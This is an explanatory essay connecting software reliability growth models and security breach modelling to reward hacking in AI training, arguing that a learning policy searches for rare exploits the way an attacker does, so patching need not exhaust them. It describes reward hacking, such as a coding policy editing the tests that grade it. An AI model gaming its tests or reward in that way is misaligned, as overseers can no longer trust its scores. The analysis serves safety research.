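# Reliability growth models and optimizers that search for exploits

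## How reliability growth models depend on a fixed pattern of use

Software reliability growth models are statistical models that use the record of failures already found and fixed to forecast how often a program will fail. Engineers have used them since the early 1970s, mostly to decide how much more testing a program needs before anyone relies on it. The models assume that a program starts with some number of defects and that each repair removes one, so failures become rarer.

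An AI system that learns by trial and error sometimes finds a way to score well that its designers didn't intend. The designers patch each exploit they find and continue training, and they hope the exploits will eventually run out. For ordinary software, reliability engineers have a careful argument that failures become rarer as faults are fixed, and they can estimate how quickly. That argument assumes that the inputs keep arriving in the same pattern.

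In software reliability, a failure is an event in which the system does something its requirements forbid, and a fault is the defect that causes it. If a booking program's date routine mishandles 29 February, the fault is always in the code, but the program fails only when somebody enters that date. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, calls the inputs that trigger a fault its fail set, and it helps to think of the fault as this region in the space of possible inputs.

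How often the program fails then depends on how often its users reach such a region. The operational profile describes this pattern of use as the set of inputs or operations that a system meets, together with the probability of each. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) traces the beginnings of the idea to a 1968 NATO conference and its developed form to work that John Musa published in 1993.

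The other terms come from security and machine learning. A policy is the learned rule by which an AI system chooses its outputs or actions. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the policy, scores the results with a reward function, and adjusts the policy toward whatever scored higher. An exploit is a way to obtain reward or access that the designers did not intend to allow, such as an attacker's way into a server or a policy's way of getting an undeserved score. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward or the test without doing the intended task. For example, a coding policy that earns reward when tests pass may learn to edit the tests. A patch is a change to a program, rule, reward function or model meant to close a known exploit.

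Defenders also look for exploits. In red-teaming, people or programs working for a system's defenders deliberately attack it. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, the weaknesses an attacker could use. In reliability terms, an exploit is a way to reach some fault's fail set, and a patch is an attempted repair.

### Two models from the 1970s

Cusick dates the first software reliability model to 1967 and the first published ones to Jelinski and Moranda, in 1971 and 1972. Theirs is still the easiest to grasp. A program begins with N faults, a number nobody knows but which does not change. Every fault that remains causes failures at the same constant average rate, φ. When the program fails, the developers remove the fault responsible. By the time they are waiting for failure number i, they have removed i − 1 faults, so the program fails at the rate

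φ × (N − (i − 1))

Plotted over time, the failure rate falls in steps of equal size as faults are removed. Suppose a program has 50 faults and each causes a failure once in 10,000 hours on average. The first failure takes about 200 hours to arrive. Once only one fault is left, the next failure takes about 10,000 hours. Every fault in this model is equally easy to trigger, so later faults are slower to appear only because fewer are left.

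Goel and Okumoto, in 1979, replaced the staircase with a smooth curve. If a single fault causes failures at rate b, the chance that it has shown itself by time t is 1 − e^(−bt). With N faults, the expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = N(1 − e^(−bt))

The slope of this curve, Nbe^(−bt), is the failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of use at a given moment. It always equals b times the expected number of undiscovered faults. Goel and Okumoto let the number of failures vary at random around m(t), so their N is an expected total, whereas Jelinski and Moranda's N is a fixed count. In *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, Pai (2002) compares the two models and finds that their formulas for the mean are identical.

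An engineer fits such a curve to a failure record and then extends it to forecast later failures. Lyu gives a typical record, with 16 failures in the first 32 hours of testing and 8 in the next 40. A Goel-Okumoto curve through those two totals has N at about 28 and b at about 0.026 per hour. (In practice engineers fit all the points by maximum likelihood.) At hour 72, the curve predicts about four remaining faults and an intensity of one failure every nine hours. After another 72 hours of testing, with repairs continuing as before, it predicts one failure every 57 hours.

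The fitted N may be unreliable. Lyu reports criticisms from the 1970s and 1980s that the estimated total is often barely above the number of failures already seen, which makes the program look nearly free of faults, and is sometimes infinite. Different models also tend to give quite different forecasts from the same data.

Both models make several assumptions. The number of faults is finite, and no new ones are added. Developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, without breaking anything else. Finding one fault does not make any other more likely to surface. Finally, the operational profile is fixed, so whoever produces the failure data must use the program the way its future users will. Lyu lists this last requirement among the field's standard assumptions with little comment. Tian (2005) is more direct in the lecture notes *Software Reliability and Safety*, writing that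 the operational profile makes the predictions meaningful but also "limits applicability".

### A ceiling that needs no failure rates

Faults are unlikely to have equal failure rates, because some lie on a path that every user takes while others cause a failure only when certain conditions coincide. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield dropped the assumption of equal rates. Instead of a best estimate, they looked for an upper bound on the failure intensity that would hold whatever the individual rates were.

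They otherwise kept the usual assumptions that removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others, that developers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that the rates stay constant because the distribution of inputs is stable.

Write rᵢ for the rate at which fault i causes failures, per hour or per run. The chance that the fault has caused no failure by time t is e^(−rᵢt). If it has caused none, it is still in the program and adds rᵢ to the intensity. If it has caused one, the developers have removed it and it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore rᵢe^(−rᵢt), and the expected intensity of the whole program is the sum over the faults:

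λ(t) = Σ rᵢe^(−rᵢt), for i = 1 to N

Nobody knows the rᵢ. But fix the time t and ask how large a single term re^(−rt) could possibly be. Its derivative with respect to r is (1 − rt)e^(−rt), which is positive while r is below 1/t, zero at r = 1/t, and negative above that. The term therefore peaks at r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e the usual constant, about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, so N faults together cannot contribute more than N times as much:

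λ(t) ≤ N/(et)

The rates drop out because a fault that causes frequent failures does not stay hidden for long. After a program has run for 1,000 hours, a fault that causes a failure every 10 hours has had about a hundred chances to appear and is almost certainly gone. A fault that causes a failure every 100,000 hours is almost certainly still there but hardly matters. The worst fault is one that causes a failure about once every 1,000 hours. It has a 37 percent chance of having remained undetected, so its expected contribution is one failure per 2,700 hours. Doubling the hours of use halves this worst-case failure rate.

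The ceiling requires only one number about the program, its number of faults N, which engineers estimate beforehand, for instance from the length of the code. Pai points out that the ceiling does not hold if the program has more faults than estimated. N must also be finite. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme of infinitely many infinitely small faults, where testing and repair do not change the failure rate. Whether the exploits in an AI system resemble a list of 50 or that extreme is an empirical question.

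The program's failure intensity reaches the upper bound only if all N faults have the same rate and t equals the reciprocal of that rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if the faults' rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the true intensity would be about a quarter of the bound.

Bishop and Bloomfield also compared the theory's minimum time between failures with failure records. The cleanest records came from PODS, an experiment with three versions of a reactor-protection program that had 31 distinct faults between them, where the testers drew random inputs from a known and stable distribution. Most of the observed times between failures were longer than the minimum. One was far shorter, and its cause was a fault that a correction had introduced. For a telephone switch in the field, the average time to failure was sometimes more than ten times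 the minimum, but it dropped back after long use, apparently as operators installed new switches whose configuration or pattern of use triggered new faults. Bishop and Bloomfield admit that these cases favor the theory, because much of the data came from industrial systems in high-volume use, where many different users average out into something like a stable profile.

The proof relies on the fixed profile through rᵢ, the failure rate of fault i. This rate is the total probability, per unit of use, of the inputs in the fault's fail set, so it depends on both the code and the users. If the users change, every rᵢ may change even if the program stays the same.

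N/(et) still depends on the usage profile, even though it contains no rᵢ. The rate appears twice in the term rᵢe^(−rᵢt). Inside the exponential, it measures how thoroughly past use has tested for the fault. In front, it measures how often the fault will cause failures from now on. The trade-off between danger and concealment exists only because these two rates are the same number. If future inputs come from a different distribution, a fault can be well hidden in past use and still cause frequent failures later, so 1/(et) no longer limits its expected contribution to the failure rate.

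### Three faults and a hundred thousand runs

Take a program with three faults. Under its present pattern of use, the common fault causes a failure once in 100 runs, the occasional fault once in 10,000, and the rare fault once in a million. A spread this wide is not contrived: Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, start from earlier findings that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which rates differ by multiples and not by small amounts. Developers remove each fault at its first failure. With t now counting runs, the formulas give:

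| Runs so far | Expected failures per run | Ceiling, 3/(et) | Chance the rare fault remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 |

The program began with about one failure per 100 runs. After 100,000 runs, its failure rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure per 1.1 million runs. This is roughly eleven thousand times lower than the initial rate and twelve times lower than the ceiling, a very good result by ordinary standards. The common fault is gone, and the occasional fault has about one chance in 22,000 of remaining. The rare fault, however, has a 0.90 probability of still being there.

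The low failure intensity is consistent with the surviving fault, because reliability growth means only that users encounter faults less often. That is enough for someone who keeps using the program as its past users did. Bishop and Bloomfield note that their result does not predict "when (or even if)" the faults will come to light. The testers would need about three million runs to be 95 percent sure of having found the rare fault.

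The testers' record would not reveal the rare fault either. After two failures, two repairs, and tens of thousands of clean runs, the record looks much the same whether the program contains the rare fault or no fault at all.

The 0.90 matters a great deal to anyone trying to reach the rare fault's inputs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* states that security analysis of language models has to consider a malicious actor, while analysts can study reliability in benign conditions, where failures come from design flaws and bugs. An attacker has no reason to follow the users' profile, and a policy rewarded in training for hitting those inputs would come to hit them more often than once in a million runs.

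### Repairs that add faults, and users who change

Reliability engineers know that their assumptions fail in practice, but they disagree about how much this matters. *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter in a National Research Council study of American defence systems, concludes that growth models have at best limited use for predicting the reliability of software under development. This is chiefly because reliability growth is often not monotonic, as corrections sometimes introduce new defects that raise the failure rate. The council's panel adds that Poisson-process models, including the Goel-Okumoto model, often give managers poor inferences and decision rules.

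Failures can still run out when repairs are imperfect. Suppose each repair introduces one new fault with probability p. Repairing the original N faults introduces pN new ones on average, repairing those introduces p²N more, and so on, for a total of N/(1 − p) repairs. With 100 original faults, that means 125 repairs if p is 0.2 and 1,000 if p is 0.9. The repairs go on forever only if p = 1, when every repair introduces a new fault. Tian's practical version of the assumption is that developers need to inject fewer faults than they remove.

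Bishop and Bloomfield also argue that faulty repairs hardly matter in the long run. If a correction at time c introduces a new fault, that fault has been in use only since c, so its expected contribution to the failure rate at time t is at most 1/(e(t − c)). Once t is much larger than c, this is nearly the same as the bound of 1/(et) for the original fault.

The algebra is right, but it works only if repairs become less frequent. If developers keep shipping new features, each with its own faults, some clocks will always be near zero. In the long run, each added fault causes one failure before it is removed, so failures occur as often as developers add faults. If they keep adding one fault per 1,000 runs, the software will eventually fail about once per 1,000 runs. The council's panel was considering software in the middle of development, while Bishop and Bloomfield were considering software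 in stable use over many years, which probably explains most of the disagreement. A model or reward function that its developers revise every few weeks is closer to the panel's case.

Slow diagnosis is easier to handle. If a fault must cause d failures before anyone traces and fixes it, the ceiling becomes Nd/(et). If faults escape diagnosis nine times out of ten, d averages ten and the ceiling is ten times higher, but it still falls as t grows.

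Clustered failures are a bigger problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study a system that acts only on demand, such as a nuclear plant's protection system, and has passed all its tests. Successive inputs often resemble one another, so a system can handle a long run of inputs correctly and then fail on a long run of others. Their model has one parameter for how often the system fails and another for how likely one failure is to follow another. A system that fails on one demand in ten has about 3 chances in 100,000 of passing 100 independent tests in a row. If its failures cluster completely, so that every test repeats the first outcome, the chance is 90 percent. Complete clustering is an extreme case, but Salako and Zhao conclude that simply assuming independence can make an assessment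 extremely optimistic.

A changed profile of use is the most serious problem, because it can invalidate the estimate even if the developers make no error. The National Research Council lists it among the weaknesses of time-based models, since the same software is highly likely to have different reliability under different profiles. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the point to AI. Two people can run the same program, and one may encounter a fault often while the other rarely does. Test results from the wrong profile bias the estimate.

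Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, worked out how large the damage can be. If fault i had rate rᵢ during T test runs and has rate r′ᵢ afterwards, the expected number of failures per run just after the change is

Σ r′ᵢe^(−rᵢT)

This is the earlier sum, but with two usage profiles instead of one. Testing under the old profile determines which faults remain, and how often those faults cause failures depends on the new profile.

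Bishop tested one of the PODS reactor programs, which reads sensor values, computes the reactor's power and decides whether to shut it down. He ran it 10,000 times on each of three kinds of random input: values spread uniformly over their range, values bunched in the middle (a normal distribution), and values bunched at the extremes. Much of the program's logic checks for extreme values, and the inputs bunched in the middle seldom reached it. Six usable segments of code out of 140 never ran.

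From the measured execution rates, Bishop computed how much the ceiling on failures should change if testers used one kind of input and operators another. Switching from middling to uniform inputs raised the ceiling by a factor of about 115, and switching from middling to extreme inputs raised it by a factor of about 346. Switching from uniform testing to middling operation lowered it slightly. Bishop then measured the failure rates of 12 known faults under each kind of input and put them into the formula above. Expected failures jumped when he switched from middling to uniform inputs, and they stayed within the rescaled ceiling.

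Changes in use may be less of a concern when a program has several modes and its users move through them in turn. Bishop and Bloomfield expect a saw-tooth pattern, with failures rising each time users enter a new mode, and the original ceiling holding again once use has covered all the modes. That is reasonable for a program that does payroll at the end of the month and tax returns in the spring. But it depends on average use becoming stable over time, which won't happen if the program keeps being used in new ways.

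Testers can also prepare for a change in use by deliberately exercising the segments of code that would otherwise run least during testing. Bishop shows that these segments carry most of the risk, so exercising them makes the result less sensitive to who uses the program later. For the reactor program, the worst rise he calculated for any later profile was about 1,060-fold after testing on middling inputs and under 7-fold after testing on uniform ones. But the calculation assumes that a fault's failure rate is proportional to how often its segment runs. Bishop concedes that this assumption can be challenged, because failure-causing values can become more common within a segment even if it runs no more often than before. A person hunting for the fault would shift the inputs that way on purpose, though ordinary users have no particular reason to.

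## Why security researchers said attackers have no fixed operational profile

Computer security routinely deals with people who search for faults on purpose, and by the early 1990s some reliability engineers wanted to know whether their mathematics could cover them. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, argued that it was worth trying, and also gave most of the reasons why it might not work. Security ratings at the time, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, graded the safeguards in a system's design but didn't show how well the system would resist attack. Littlewood and colleagues wanted a measure of that resistance, similar to a failure rate.

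### Effort in place of time

Most reliability terms also apply to security. A security breach counts as a failure, and a vulnerability is a kind of fault. The inputs now include everything an attacker might try, and Littlewood and colleagues count eavesdropping on network traffic and bribing staff among them.

Some breaches are accidental, such as when an ordinary user comes across a file that should have been locked. Littlewood and colleagues think existing reliability methods can handle accidental breaches, and they focus instead on deliberate ones.

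For intended breaches, Littlewood and colleagues replace time with effort, which combines the attacker's money, hours, skill and experience. A program with a faulty date routine is at risk whenever people use it, but a system with a vulnerability may run for years without a breach because nobody has attacked it. Those years are very little evidence of what would happen if somebody did. Much of the effort may never touch the system, since an attacker can practice on a different machine. Offering a bribe takes no time, but a bigger bribe is more likely to work. With a Trojan horse (a flaw that someone plants during development), nearly all the effort comes before the system is running.

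A system's owner would still like an answer in years, which takes one model of breaches per unit of effort and another of how much effort attackers spend per year. Littlewood and colleagues attempted only the first, because they had little data on the second and thought it more natural to treat resistance to a given effort as a property of the system. Reliability engineers can usually skip the second model because hours of use are a good enough measure of the load on a program.

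### Attackers who learn

Littlewood and colleagues give several reasons to think that attackers don't spend their effort in a stable pattern. If they did, the growth models would work as before, with effort in place of time.

Attackers learn from failed attempts. Suppose a door has a four-digit code and an attacker never repeats a guess. Her first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, but after 9,000 wrong guesses the next one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A fixed operational profile describes someone who types random codes and forgets each one, so every guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the attacker's list of wrong codes is worth money even before she opens the door, because another attacker could buy it and start from there.

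Attackers also abandon a line of attack once they think they have exhausted it, so those inputs become less likely. In ordinary reliability work, engineers can in principle list every possible input beforehand, even if the list would be too long to write out. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible attack, because attackers sometimes have to invent new ones. An attack with no chance of occurring at the start may become likely as the attacker learns the system. The researchers conclude that security will never have the fixed operational profile found in reliability.

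In Bishop's formula for a change of use, each fault contributes r′e^(−rT), where r is its old rate, r′ is its new rate and T is the amount of past testing. If an attacker invents an attack that nobody could have imagined during testing, r is zero for the fault it exploits. The exponential is then 1 however large T is, so the fault contributes its full new rate and past testing gives no protection against the attack.

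Littlewood and colleagues then partly take back this argument. They call the distinction "rather subtle", because nature also produces inputs that engineers could have anticipated but didn't. The two cases look alike to the owner, who sees inputs he had not thought of in both. The same thing happens when users discover that a program's specification was wrong. In a footnote, Littlewood and colleagues even wonder whether nature might be more surprising than attackers, since attackers and owners are all human and share much of their culture. They suggest that one can perhaps go on treating security as a matter of probability while being wary of the details, but they leave the question to experiment.

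This reply is right that probability can describe an owner's uncertainty about an inventive attacker, just as it can describe his uncertainty about the weather. But the growth models also require each fault's new rate to equal its old one, and the owner's uncertainty doesn't ensure that. So security can still be treated probabilistically, but the objection defeats the forecast of steadily rarer breaches.

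### The effort to the next breach

The central quantity in the proposal is the security function

R(e) = P(E > e)

where E is the effort that the next breach will take. R(e) is the probability that the system is still unbreached after attackers have spent effort e. It starts at 1 and falls. The hazard rate h(e) is the chance of a breach from the next small amount of effort, per unit of effort, given that none has happened so far.

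The simplest case is the exponential, R(e) = e^(−μe), in which the hazard is a constant μ. An attacker who has spent a thousand hours is no closer to success than one who is just starting. In reliability this assumption is often reasonable, even when the chance of failure differs between inputs and neighboring inputs are related, as long as the relation is limited and the chance of failure has no trend over time.

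With a single attacker, the hazard is likely to show a trend. A sensible attacker first tries whatever offers the best chance for the least effort, so the hazard falls once her good ideas have failed and only poor ones remain. But what she learns from those failures tends to raise it, as with the door code. Littlewood and colleagues think the two effects might cancel, which would restore the exponential as an approximation, but they give no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

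The exponential is easier to justify for a system with many casual attackers. If they come one after another, and each tries a few things and leaves, the whole stream may look steady even though no individual attacker is. But the exponential then implies that only total effort matters, so a thousand people who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues ask whether that is reasonable. It probably isn't, since the thousand people may all try the same few well-known tricks.

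R(e) may also never reach zero. The three-fault program from the previous section illustrates this. After 100,000 test runs, the rare fault has a 0.90 chance of still being there. Suppose an attacker has worked out how to hit its inputs once in every 100 tries, and ignore the other two faults, which are almost certainly gone. With e counting tries,

R(e) ≈ 0.10 + 0.90e^(−e/100)

After 100 tries, the chance that the program is still unbreached is about 43 percent. After 500 it is 10.6 percent, and it hardly falls further because in one case out of ten there is no fault to find. If the fault exists, the attacker's chance of success per try is constant, but she doesn't know whether it exists, so her estimate of the hazard falls with each failure. By the 500th failure she should be about 94 percent sure that the fault is absent, and she would do well to try something else, which changes the operational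 profile.

### Student attackers on working machines

Littlewood and colleagues called for experiments with "tame" attackers, and some of them were already running one with Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes this pilot. The target was 22 Sun workstations and a shared file server, all in regular use by other people. The experimenters planted no vulnerabilities and left the configuration as the vendor recommended. They wanted 10 to 15 attackers and chose final-year engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time, such as members of the university's computer club. Each student had an ordinary user account and could physically reach the workstations but not the server.

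An attacker's effort was hard to measure. Olovsson and colleagues thought it should include education, skill and experience as well as time and money, but they had no obvious way to combine these. They partly avoided the problem by recruiting students with similar expertise to act as attackers. They also had to restrict what the students did, because other people needed the machines, and they relied on the students to report their own activities accurately. They presented the pilot mainly as a test of whether such experiments were feasible.

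A few years later, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) reported results that bear on R(e). *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* used data from an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded their activities. It proposed that an attack has three phases. Breaches are rare in the learning phase, and those that happen are mostly luck. They become much more common in the standard attack phase, then rare again in the innovative attack phase, when attackers have to come up with something new.

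Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) report in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that breaches in the middle phase were statistically equivalent and that the times between them were exponentially distributed. They infer that traditional reliability methods could apply to security after all.

This supports the reply that Littlewood and colleagues made to their own argument, because human attackers, who were presumably learning as they went, produced the same exponential distribution as random failures. But the finding covers only one of three phases, when attackers are using standard methods and their repertoire is more or less fixed. Over a whole attack, the hazard goes from low to high and back to low, which fits neither a constant rate nor a steady trend. The objection about inventive attackers concerns the last phase, where breaches are few and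 so there is little data. The students were also amateurs working under rules, so they are a poor guide to how long a determined professional would stay in that phase or what she would find there.

Exponential times between breaches do not show reliability growth. Waiting times in the Jelinski-Moranda model are also exponential, but the rate drops with every repair. If the students' breaches were statistically equivalent throughout the phase, their rate was not dropping. Such data may help an owner estimate how often breaches will occur, but they are not evidence that breaches will eventually stop.

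### What vulnerability databases leave out

Few owners can hire students to attack their systems, but public databases list thousands of vulnerabilities. In the 2000s, several research groups fitted reliability growth models to these lists. Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, concluded that most of this work was theoretically unsound. The work also counts vulnerability reports, which differ from breaches, since an attacker may use a vulnerability for months before anyone reports it, and many reported vulnerabilities have never led to a breach. For a developer, a report is still the natural equivalent of a failure, because it allows a repair.

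Ozment identifies four assumptions behind reliability growth models that are hard to satisfy with vulnerability data. The first concerns effort. If two people search for a week and find one vulnerability, it took two weeks of work, but the database records only a date, not how skilled they were or whether they worked part-time. Ozment knew of no database that recorded effort accurately. Some researchers had used the number of people running a program as a substitute, but he found no evidence that the number of searchers keeps pace with the number of users. A program in the news may suddenly attract many more searchers, and the rise in its vulnerability count then reflects the added searchers more than the code. Ozment thought the problem was unlikely to be solved, because most searchers work outside the company whose product they examine. A model can at best describe discovery under the conditions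 that held while the data were collected, so it becomes unreliable if those conditions change.

The second assumption is that testing resembles later use. Many vulnerabilities depend on an adversary deliberately entering data that no normal user would enter, so testing that copies normal use will tend to miss them. Ozment also cites the software engineers Kitchenham and Linkman, who argued that using an operational profile makes it obsolete. Testers who concentrate on the most common operations remove most of the faults there, so the remaining faults are mainly in the operations they neglected because of the profile.

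Growth models also assume that discoveries are independent, and Ozment considers this the main shortcoming of the existing work. A programmer who makes a mistake once often repeats it. Suppose someone always copies data of a certain length into a buffer that is one byte too short. Whoever finds the first instance will look for the others and probably find them quickly. Gopalakrishna and Spafford tested for such dependence in five widely used server programs and found that some types of vulnerability were discovered independently and others were not. One remedy is to count a group of related vulnerabilities as a single discovery. Ozment did this with his own data, but when he later tested the data, he still found dependence for some types of vulnerability.

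Sometimes the new idea applies to everybody's code. When searchers first understood that integer overflows (numbers that grow too large for the space a program allots them) could be a security problem, they had a new class of vulnerability to look for. Ozment says that such a discovery can produce a spike in the number of vulnerabilities found and is "conceptually equivalent to an expansion of the operational profile". Littlewood and colleagues had described the same enlargement of the attack space for an individual attacker, but here it happens to the entire community at once.

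An example shows how the expansion affects a forecast. Suppose searchers report 16 vulnerabilities in a program in the first year, then 8, 4 and 2 in the next three. The Goel-Okumoto curve through these points levels off at N = 32, so two should be left. In the fifth year someone publishes a new technique, and searchers report 20. The curve was a reasonable description of the vulnerabilities that the old methods could find, but N did not include the others, and the first four years of data could not have revealed them.

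The fourth assumption, that the code stays the same, fails here as it does for ordinary programs, because developers keep adding features and patches. Ozment criticizes one study for combining two major versions of Microsoft's web server into a single record, and a later one that separated the versions but still ignored the updates within each. Researchers can correct for this with enough work, as Ozment did in earlier research by finding out when each vulnerability had entered the code.

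He still thought the models held promise if researchers tested for dependence, kept software versions separate and stated their assumptions. But he withdrew his earlier proposal that customers could use them to compare the security of two products, calling it premature.

### Security problems that ordinary users find

There is evidence that the classical models can work for security problems when nobody is attacking. Lee, Vouk and Williams (2013), in *Using software reliability models for security assessment*, studied security problems that came up in normal use of Fedora, a free Linux operating system sponsored by Red Hat. They found that these problems were rare and arrived at a roughly constant rate. The reports often fitted a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a given average rate, a basic assumption of models such as Goel and Okumoto's. For Fedora 15, they also fitted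 an S-shaped growth curve and judged that it could effectively predict how many security problems remained. They say that this may not describe how the system behaves under attack.

Subramani (2014), in *Security Profile of Fedora*, extended the work to four releases, following each for about 40 weeks. For Fedora 15, users reported tens or hundreds of ordinary problems a week but only a few security problems. The ordinary reports declined as more people used the release, while the security reports stayed about level. Security problems rose from about 1 percent of new reports in the first week to between 30 and 60 percent by week 38. Ordinary use apparently led to the removal of ordinary faults but left most vulnerabilities in place, as one would expect if users seldom enter the inputs that trigger vulnerabilities.

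Subramani reads the constant rate of reports as a sign that the product's security reliability was not growing. That conclusion depends on counting reports per week. The number of installations was rising, so the number of reports per hour of use may have been falling. Ozment's first problem is similar, but concerns effort instead of use.

A steady rate of reports is also a weak basis for estimating how many problems remain. Suppose users report two security problems a week for 40 weeks. The program could have 800 vulnerabilities, each with a 1 in 400 chance of surfacing in a given week, or 8,000, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance. The expected totals after 40 weeks are 76 and 80, and random variation would easily hide the difference. Subramani reports that some models could still successfully estimate the remaining problems, but that they predicted security problems less well than ordinary problems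 because security problems were so rare and their rate showed no real decline.

The Fedora results don't contradict Ozment or Littlewood and colleagues, who had expected reliability methods to suit accidental breaches. The results are good evidence that statistics can describe vulnerabilities, as they can other faults. Whether reliability methods are suitable depends on who is searching, and Subramani in effect accepts this by proposing that testers add attack-like tests to those that imitate normal use.

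### When attackers search the way testers do

Supporters of open-source software said that publishing a program's code lets more people find and fix its vulnerabilities, and opponents said that it helps attackers. In 2002 the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson used reliability growth models to show, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, that the two effects cancel exactly under the standard assumptions.

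He starts from a result close to Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling. In a large system with many faults, after t random tests with each fault removed when found, the failure rate is about K/t over a wide range of t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. In the notation of the previous section,

Σ rᵢe^(−rᵢt) ≈ K/t

If hiding the source code made every fault s times harder to find for attackers only, each rᵢ in front of the exponential would become rᵢ/s and the rate of breaches would drop to K/(st). But hiding the code slows the testers as well, so they remove fewer faults. The rate inside the exponential also becomes rᵢ/s, which has the same effect as replacing t with t/s. The sum is then (1/s) × K/(t/s), which is K/t again.

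Anderson's example makes bugs seven times harder to find. A bug that took 10 minutes to find now takes over an hour. Yet 10,000 hours of testing still produce a program that runs for about 10,000 hours between failures. The testers remove fewer bugs, but the ones they miss are harder to hit by the same factor.

How much does this depend on attackers searching in the same way as testers? They don't have to be equally fast. If an attacker finds every fault ten times as quickly as a tester, all the terms grow by ten and the breach rate is still proportional to 1/t. What the argument does need is the same factor for every fault. Write aᵢ for the rate at which the attacker hits fault i. After the testers have finished, her rate of success is

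Σ aᵢe^(−rᵢt)

and this follows K/t only if the aᵢ are proportional to the rᵢ. So attackers must have the same relative preferences as testers, even if they have more skill.

In the three-fault program, after 100,000 test runs, an attacker who is ten times faster at everything has about 1 chance in 110,000 of a breach on her next try. The attacker who can hit the rare fault once in 100 tries has about 1 chance in 110. The rare fault would have given her 1 chance in 100 if nobody had ever tested the program, so the testing has reduced her chance by only about a tenth.

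Anderson notes that the models assume random testing, whereas real testers concentrate on cases that interest them or suit their equipment. He adds that a program one person has tested until it seems very reliable may quickly show new bugs when a second person tries it. His answer is that an attacker gains from concentrating on one part of the code only if she is better than the defenders at choosing where to look. If bugs are scattered at random, no part should be more rewarding than another.

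The answer works only if testing has been evenly spread too. If testers have neglected a device driver, more of its original bugs remain, so an attacker will do better searching there even if the bugs were evenly spread at first. Anderson himself implies that testing is uneven when he says that a component's assurance depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, and that volunteers mostly fix the failures that irritate them. He also says that experienced testers know most bugs are in recently added code, which is hard to reconcile with bugs being randomly distributed.

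In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, Anderson assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics, that they are independent and identically distributed, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson cites a study by Eric Rescorla as evidence that vulnerabilities can be considered independent. According to Ozment, however, Rescorla stated independence as an assumption in that study and did not test it.

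The later version also describes two cases in which the people looking for flaws changed but the system did not. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, worked hard to break the encryption. The second case is the processors that protect the PINs of cash machine customers. These had been in use for some 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention, so their record reflected ordinary use by bank customers and was very little evidence of how they would withstand attackers. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson says that the technology became largely ineffective.

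Attackers can have the advantage even when they search exactly like testers. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. Because there are so many, an attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours will find and fix about a thousand. The chance that the attacker's bug is among these is about 1 in 1,000, and after the fixes, the next attacker will need about 1,001 hours to find a bug.

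## What changes when the inputs come from a learning policy

Suppose the three-fault program from the first section now grades the work of a policy in training. Any work that triggers one of its faults gets undeserved full marks. At first the policy triggers each fault as often as the program's old users did. These rates will probably change, for two reasons.

The inputs from a learning policy change through search and growth. In search, training raises the probability of whatever scores well, including exploits, so the policy triggers the same faults more often. In growth, developers keep replacing their policies with more capable ones, which can carry out exploits that the earlier ones couldn't. Both happen at once when a human attacker learns from experience, but machine learning researchers can study them separately, by training one model for longer or by training a bigger model for the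 same time.

Bishop's formula for a change of use is r′e^(−rT), where r is the rate at which a fault was triggered under the old use, r′ is its rate under the new use, and T is the length of past testing. Search raises r′ for faults that the policy already triggers occasionally, and past testing may have removed some of these. Growth makes r′ positive for faults whose old rate was zero, which past testing cannot have removed.

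### How training amplifies a rare exploit

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a batch of outputs, or samples, with some randomness in each. The training program scores the batch, adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and draws the next batch from the adjusted policy. A behavior that scored well then appears more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it.

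*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on how the programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero arrived at new ideas in the board game Go. Their training process kept trying new strategies and adopted the ones that worked, and millions of small discoveries added up to moves that no human had considered. The paper collects 26 anecdotes about learning systems, and in many of them the same process found a loophole instead.

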